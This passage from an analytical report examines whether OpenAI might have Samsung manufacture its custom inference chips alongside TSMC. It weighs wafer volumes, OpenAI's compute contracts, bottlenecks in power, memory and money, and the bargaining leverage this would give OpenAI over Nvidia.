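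Samsung's size also fits this explanation better. Its foundry business was much smaller than TSMC's and, as Hsiao pointed out, was running out of capacity. It could be a real help to a company that needed a few thousand extra wafers a month, but only a limited help to one that had outgrown TSMC.

A report relayed by TrendForce drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. It said Google, Nvidia and AMD had already reserved much of TSMC's capacity, so OpenAI might struggle to make its chips at the scale needed for meaningful savings. On that view, a search for another foundry could be a sign that OpenAI was having trouble building enough chips to make the programme worthwhile.

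Broadcom's confidence about its 2027 shipments suggests that OpenAI may not be short of wafers, which is a good objection to the explanation based on share. TSMC also makes room for accelerator designers when they have chips ready to build. Chen reports that Amazon's cloud business had recently sent more AI chip designs to TSMC, and that its chip unit, Annapurna, was getting more 3nm capacity. OpenAI might solve a shortage the same way, without leaving TSMC. If so, neither explanation works, and a Samsung-made processor would more likely be insurance or a way to bargain.

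### What would change the answer

Volume could be the better explanation for a second foundry if the Gen 2 programme were much larger. At Jalapeño's power and a yield of 42 dies per wafer, each gigawatt needs about 19,000 wafers. OpenAI would have to install about 11 gigawatts a year to use a tenth of TSMC's 3nm capacity at the end of 2026, and about 18 gigawatts a year to use all the capacity UBS expects Broadcom to get in 2027. The existing agreement averages 3.3 gigawatts a year.

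Gen 2 could also need more silicon for each gigawatt. OpenAI wants better performance per watt, which it could get by using more circuits and running them more slowly. If Gen 2 had two dies of Jalapeño's size and the system still drew 1.25 kilowatts per package, 10 gigawatts would take about 10,600 wafers a month. That would be more than a tenth of TSMC's expected 2nm capacity at the end of 2026, although TSMC plans to more than double its annual 2nm capacity in 2027.

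The patent that Wccftech describes shows one compute die with 20 HBM stacks, more than three times as many as Jalapeño has. A chip like that would greatly increase OpenAI's need for HBM without using more processor wafers. The bridges between its dies, which can contain memory controllers, would need extra silicon. Samsung could conceivably make the bridges while TSMC made the processor, and OpenAI would then be using two foundries for reasons unrelated to the number of accelerators.

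The best evidence would be the value of a contract, which became public in Tesla's case. At $20,000 a wafer and 20 usable dies per wafer, Samsung could make the processors for all 10 gigawatts for about $8 billion. A $1 billion order would cover about 1.25 gigawatts and would suggest that OpenAI was adding to a limited supply from TSMC. An order well above $8 billion would mean that Tom's Hardware was right about the volume and that OpenAI was planning far more of its own chips than it has announced.

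## What Samsung would change in OpenAI's compute strategy

Two weeks before Harrison Kim spoke in Seoul, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), described the company's compute strategy in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* as "Build for breadth, own for leverage". Training, high-volume inference and always-on agents place different demands on chips, networks and power supplies, and the best supplier for each keeps changing. OpenAI therefore buys from many companies and tries to run each job on the system that does it best for the money. It designs hardware itself only where working on the model, software, chip, memory and network together brings a large enough gain, as Friar says it does with Jalapeño.

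Friar mostly uses "leverage" to mean an engineering advantage, since a company that controls several layers of a system can improve them together. But she also writes that credible alternatives help OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline", which is bargaining leverage.

Friar lists Microsoft, Nvidia, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave, Oracle, SB Energy and SoftBank as partners. The list includes no foundry or memory maker. Even TSMC, which makes Jalapeño, is missing, so we can infer little about a foundry deal from Samsung's absence. The list does suggest that the breadth Friar had in mind was among chip designers, cloud companies and data-centre developers.

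### The portfolio in December 2026

OpenAI and its chip suppliers usually state their agreements in gigawatts, while the cloud companies state theirs in dollars. One rented GPU can count towards both a chip agreement and a cloud contract, because OpenAI already runs Nvidia systems in data centres belonging to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

| Supplier | Agreement | Size | Position in December 2026 |
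|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | February 2026 | 3 GW for inference, 2 GW for training | Uses Vera Rubin systems, which began shipping in the summer |
| Nvidia and SB Energy | August 2026, Ohio campus | 8 GW, 20-year lease | First 800 MW expected by 2028 |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 GW by the end of 2029 | First Jalapeño systems due by year end |
| AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW over several chip generations | 457 MW placed with the cloud company TensorWave, starting in the first half of 2027 |
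| Cerebras | January 2026 | 750 MW, about $20 billion | Deliveries run to 2028 |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion | Signed |
| Oracle | 2025 | About $300 billion | Oracle says it has the funding for its current build-out |
| AWS | November 2025 and February 2026 | $138 billion, including about 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips | Trainium4 deliveries expected from 2027 |
| CoreWeave | 2025 | $22.4 billion | OpenAI can cancel part |
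| Google | October 2026 | Undisclosed | OpenAI says it plans to buy TPUs |

The Nvidia figures have changed the most. OpenAI (2025) announced a September 2025 letter of intent between the companies for at least 10 gigawatts, under which Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed that capacity. According to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026), the companies replaced that unfinished framework in February 2026 with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares by Nvidia. A week later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) confirmed the investment and the 5 gigawatts in the table.

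Early figures for the Ohio site were also too high. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described a possible $250 billion backstop for a 10-gigawatt campus, plus $350 billion of chip financing. The agreement that Nvidia (2026) announced in August is for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, powered by at least 10 gigawatts of new generating capacity, so the 8- and 10-gigawatt figures can describe the same site. Nvidia's credit support covers the first 4.25 gigawatts.

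Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of the OpenAI project, not to "spend" that much, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) says. According to Dina's *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (2026), the guarantee protects the value of the data centres and doesn't cover OpenAI's rent. TechInsights's claim that Nvidia is guaranteeing OpenAI's investments is therefore too broad.

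Under its agreement with AMD, OpenAI received warrants, not the 10 per cent stake reported in HotHardware's *OpenAI Taps Amazon AWS To Scale AI Compute On NVIDIA Blackwell*. The warrants let it buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) says the TensorWave capacity is part of the agreement's 6 gigawatts, so it should not be added to that total.

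OpenAI's original $38 billion contract with AWS was for Nvidia GPUs. The February expansion added $100 billion over eight years and included Trainium chips (OpenAI, 2026). At the same time, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of which depends on conditions the companies did not publish.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which tracks signed contracts, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion. Oracle, Microsoft and AWS account for $688 billion of this, and CoreWeave and Cerebras for the other $42.4 billion. These five companies make up the whole total, so it must exclude the agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and the Ohio lease. CoreWeave's contracts come to $22.4 billion, which leaves $20 billion for Cerebras, about twice what the press reported when OpenAI signed with it in January.

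An older total of roughly $1.4 trillion, which Parameter repeated in November 2025, dates from before OpenAI and Nvidia dropped their first framework. The gap between that total and the $730.4 billion does not mean that OpenAI cancelled half its contracts.

It is unclear how firm the smaller total is. AIStockWire found no public terms on whether OpenAI can cancel the $688 billion. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that OpenAI had "contracted" its $250 billion. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's cloud business in the same negotiation, which left OpenAI freer to use other clouds.

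Google is the newest supplier and was not on Friar's list. *Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in late October that it planned to buy Google's accelerators, the same week Oracle became the first large cloud company outside Google to offer them.

### What Jalapeño can replace

Jalapeño handles only inference, so OpenAI still needs other companies' hardware to train its models. It currently relies mainly on Nvidia's, and the February agreement sets aside 2 gigawatts for training. Axios concludes that OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Axios that the company would need all of Jalapeño, Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD.

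OpenAI's own chips can still help with training indirectly. GPUs can both train models and run them, so if Jalapeño handles some of ChatGPT's workload, OpenAI can use the freed GPUs for training. This works only for GPUs that OpenAI controls and can connect into a large enough cluster. A few hundred spare GPUs in each of twenty data centres would be much less useful than the same total in one building.

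Reinforcement learning also blurs the boundary. A model uses inference to make many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training system adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. OpenAI could in principle run the attempts on Jalapeño and send the results to GPUs that update the weights, but it would then have to send each update back to the Jalapeño racks. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers are interested in using a million attempts at once, which would require a great deal of inference beyond what customers use.

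Even some ordinary inference might not move to Jalapeño. TechInsights points out that business customers build products around a particular model and expect it to stay available for years. OpenAI would have to adapt and retest an old model before moving it, and the saving might not justify the work if few people use the model. New models with many users are better candidates.

A Samsung-made version of an OpenAI chip would have the same uses as a TSMC-made one. Samsung could make more inference hardware for OpenAI, but a training chip would require a different design.

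### Many designers, one foundry

At least six companies design OpenAI's accelerators, but TSMC makes Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, AMD's MI455X, Amazon's Trainium3, Google's TPUs, Cerebras's processors and Jalapeño. It also makes the AMD processors that send work to Jalapeño and the Broadcom switches that connect the racks.

Using several designers protects OpenAI if one of them produces a flawed chip, raises its prices or favours another customer. It gives much less protection against a problem at TSMC. Suppose four designers all use TSMC, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing to deliver in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all four fail is 0.01 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that TSMC stops shipping, the chance of getting nothing from any of them rises to about 2 per cent, and a fifth designer that also used TSMC would hardly reduce it.

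If Samsung made one of those four chips, with the same 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of getting nothing would fall to about 0.2 per cent. That is a large improvement, but in most of the cases where it helped, OpenAI would receive only the Samsung-made chip. Accelerators already in data centres would keep running through a stoppage, which would mainly threaten growth and replacements.

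Samsung's contribution would depend on how much of OpenAI's computing capacity ran on chips it made. The capacity in the table totals about 32 gigawatts, counting both Nvidia agreements in full, and OpenAI's own chips account for 10 of those. If Samsung made the processors for 3 of those 10, it would supply a little over 9 per cent of the total. OpenAI would have a second foundry for its own designs but would still depend on TSMC for nearly everything else.

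OpenAI may get Samsung-made processors through Nvidia without ordering any from Samsung. Samsung's foundry already makes Nvidia's LPU inference chip, which Nvidia could use for some of the 3 gigawatts of inference capacity it supplies to OpenAI. Neither OpenAI's nor Nvidia's announcement mentions this possibility.

Cerebras is also an exception, because its processor needs neither HBM nor CoWoS packaging. The processor is the size of a whole wafer and keeps a model's weights in memory on the silicon itself. This helps OpenAI with a shortage of memory but makes any shortage of wafers worse, because storing weights this way takes far more wafer area. Cerebras's WSE-3, introduced in 2024, holds 44 gigabytes, so half a terabyte of weights would fill twelve of them, each using one TSMC wafer. Three Jalapeño packages have enough HBM to hold the same weights.

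### Which limit binds?

An accelerator needs electricity, memory, a package, a processor die and somebody to pay for it. The number that OpenAI can install in a year is the smallest of five numbers:

*N* = min(*power* / 1.25 kW, *HBM stacks* / 6, *packages*, *usable dies*, *money* / $30,000)

The first two divisors come from Jalapeño, and the $30,000 is the illustrative price used earlier for an accelerator with its share of the building and equipment. Suppose OpenAI has power for 1 million accelerators, memory for 1.1 million, money for 1.2 million, packages for 1.3 million and dies for 1.5 million. It could install only 1 million, even if Samsung supplied another 500,000 dies, because it has power for no more.

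Power was the tightest constraint in August 2026, according to Shan and colleagues. An operator can order more chips much faster than it can get a bigger grid connection, and it also needs cooling and backup power to match. Some companies have put gas turbines beside their data centres to avoid waiting for the grid. In Ohio, SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build their own power generation and invest at least $4.2 billion in the regional grid, but the first computers there will not run until about 2028.

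OpenAI cannot use all the power it has secured for its own chips. The Ohio campus, which might provide 8 gigawatts, will host only Nvidia's systems, and TensorWave runs only AMD's. For Jalapeño and its successors, including any Gen 3 chip that Samsung makes, OpenAI has to find space with Microsoft and other partners, or on sites it develops itself.

Memory is sold out through 2027 and is probably the next limit on OpenAI's compute. Samsung's memory business could ease that limit if OpenAI won a larger allocation, but a second foundry would not. Samsung could also ease the packaging shortage, whichever foundry made the dies. Broadcom's confidence about its 2027 shipments suggests that the supply of processor wafers is not holding OpenAI back.

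The order of bottlenecks could change by the time Samsung can deliver. If several large sites get power in 2028 and memory makers finish new factories, OpenAI might run short of processor dies. A second foundry would be valuable then, but only if OpenAI had commissioned the layout before the shortage began.

### Can OpenAI pay?

Shan and colleagues wrote in August that OpenAI's budget did not limit it. Reports since then have made money look more like a constraint.

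In September the press put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. In October *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reported a correction to about $50 billion. The figure was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20 per cent below the company's internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, and companies calculate it differently. OpenAI combines current subscriptions with a forecast of usage, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

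*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose almost 50 per cent to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. Landymore gives the operating loss as $13.5 billion, presumably because that figure includes costs left out of the adjusted one.

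OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available, it would last nearly three years at the present rate, but the large contracts have hardly begun. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the Oracle contract would run for about five years, or an average of $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's annualised revenue.

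OpenAI is also finding it harder to raise outside money. In November, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a stock-market listing until 2027. Forlini reports that by December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round, even after lowering both the valuation and the amount.

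OpenAI's suppliers carry some of this risk. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oracle has secured the money to build what OpenAI ordered, some of it from Oracle's own suppliers. OpenAI still has to pay for the service once it exists. According to CentrumXP, Microsoft has disclosed $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI and $6 billion that OpenAI owed it at the end of June 2026. Cerebras is more exposed because it is much smaller. Prior writes in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (2026) that Cerebras' relationship with OpenAI affects its share price more than any of that month's technology partnerships.

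OpenAI could still afford to port a chip to Samsung. The earlier illustrative cost of $500 million is about four days of this year's expected cash burn. Installing the extra chips afterwards would cost more, at $3 billion for 100,000 accelerators priced at $30,000 each. A second foundry would therefore increase OpenAI's need for money, unless the extra chips quickly earned more than they cost.

Flat revenue doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI needs fewer chips, because it has been cutting prices and customers can use more without paying more. If the average price of a token fell by 30 per cent while revenue stayed the same, OpenAI would be generating 43 per cent more tokens. Its costs would then matter even more, which strengthens the case for an efficient inference chip. Friar argued in August that cheaper intelligence leads people to use so much more of it that revenue grows. Two flat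 months are too few to refute that, but they are a poor start to the quarter.

Samsung might also be able to help OpenAI financially. Nvidia and Amazon invested in OpenAI around the time they agreed to supply it, AMD gave it warrants, and Broadcom is helping with financing. Samsung's memory profits are large enough for it to offer similar terms. There is no report that it has, and with memory sold out, it has little need to pay to attract customers.

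OpenAI is also competing for capacity with Anthropic, which is in better financial shape. Anthropic had $16.96 billion of revenue in the third quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million, although it counts sales through cloud partners more generously than OpenAI does. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancellable, with exceptions such as a serious breach by the supplier. A foundry might well prefer that kind of customer when allocating its capacity.

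### How other companies get their chips

Google has gone furthest with its own accelerators. It designs its TPUs with Broadcom's help, uses them for both training and inference, and rents or sells them to others. Parekh reports that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments involve TPUs, so Google can now spread its design costs over a large outside market. OpenAI is keeping Jalapeño for its own use, so it has no outside sales to help cover the chip's design costs.

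Amazon designs Trainium through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs and rents it to customers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA chips have mattered less so far. Shan and colleagues write that neither company's programme has made a successful start, although both began much earlier than OpenAI's. They take this as evidence that avoiding Nvidia's profit margin is not enough to make a custom chip succeed. Microsoft and Meta still buy heavily from Nvidia.

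Anthropic has relied on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. In August it confirmed that it wanted to design its own, according to Axios. It has reportedly placed an order with Samsung's foundry, but this is still unconfirmed.

TSMC makes the main accelerators for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Google and Amazon have reportedly considered Samsung for future chips, but neither has announced an order. OpenAI would therefore differ from these companies if it used Samsung for a flagship accelerator, and it has much less experience than Google or Amazon.

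### Leverage over Nvidia, or most of the inference?

TechInsights expects Jalapeño to reduce OpenAI's inference costs and give it leverage in negotiations with Nvidia and other suppliers, but not to replace Nvidia. If 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems cost $150 billion, even a 3 per cent discount would save $4.5 billion, several times what most companies spend designing a chip. To offer that discount, Nvidia would have to believe that OpenAI could buy less from it, and Jalapeño's benchmark results make that more credible.

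The Ohio lease weakens this argument. OpenAI has agreed to use up to 8 gigawatts at a site where it can install only Nvidia's accelerators, not even its own. It can still delay an upgrade there or send new work elsewhere, but Nvidia knows that the buildings would be expensive to leave empty. Nvidia is also now a shareholder and a source of credit for OpenAI's landlord, so a hard negotiation could hurt OpenAI in ways beyond chip prices.

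Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño "a real high volume ASIC", and the published plans support that description. Broadcom expects 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027. If OpenAI's 3 gigawatts of Nvidia inference capacity were also running by then, Jalapeño would provide 30 per cent of the combined capacity. Broadcom expects 5 gigawatts or more from Jalapeño and Gen 2 together, which would raise the two chips' share above 60 per cent, at least until Ohio opened. OpenAI would hardly need three generations of chips and a 10-gigawatt agreement if it only wanted to put pressure on a supplier.

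So far, though, OpenAI has samples and a small first deployment, and funding for the later gigawatts is uncertain. A chip programme's purpose can also change. If Gen 2 is late or Nvidia offers much better terms, OpenAI could keep its own chips at a gigawatt or two and use them mainly to hold prices down.

Samsung could strengthen OpenAI's bargaining position with Nvidia. OpenAI can threaten to replace some Nvidia GPUs with its own chips, but it relies on TSMC for the wafers, and Nvidia is a far larger TSMC customer. The threat would be more believable if Samsung made the chips.

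If OpenAI's own chips instead end up running most of its inference, the main benefit of a second foundry would be a more reliable supply. If TSMC failed to deliver a shipment of Jalapeño in 2027, OpenAI could cover the shortfall with other companies' hardware. By 2029 it might not find several gigawatts of substitutes at any price, particularly if the same failure had stopped TSMC's deliveries to Nvidia and AMD.
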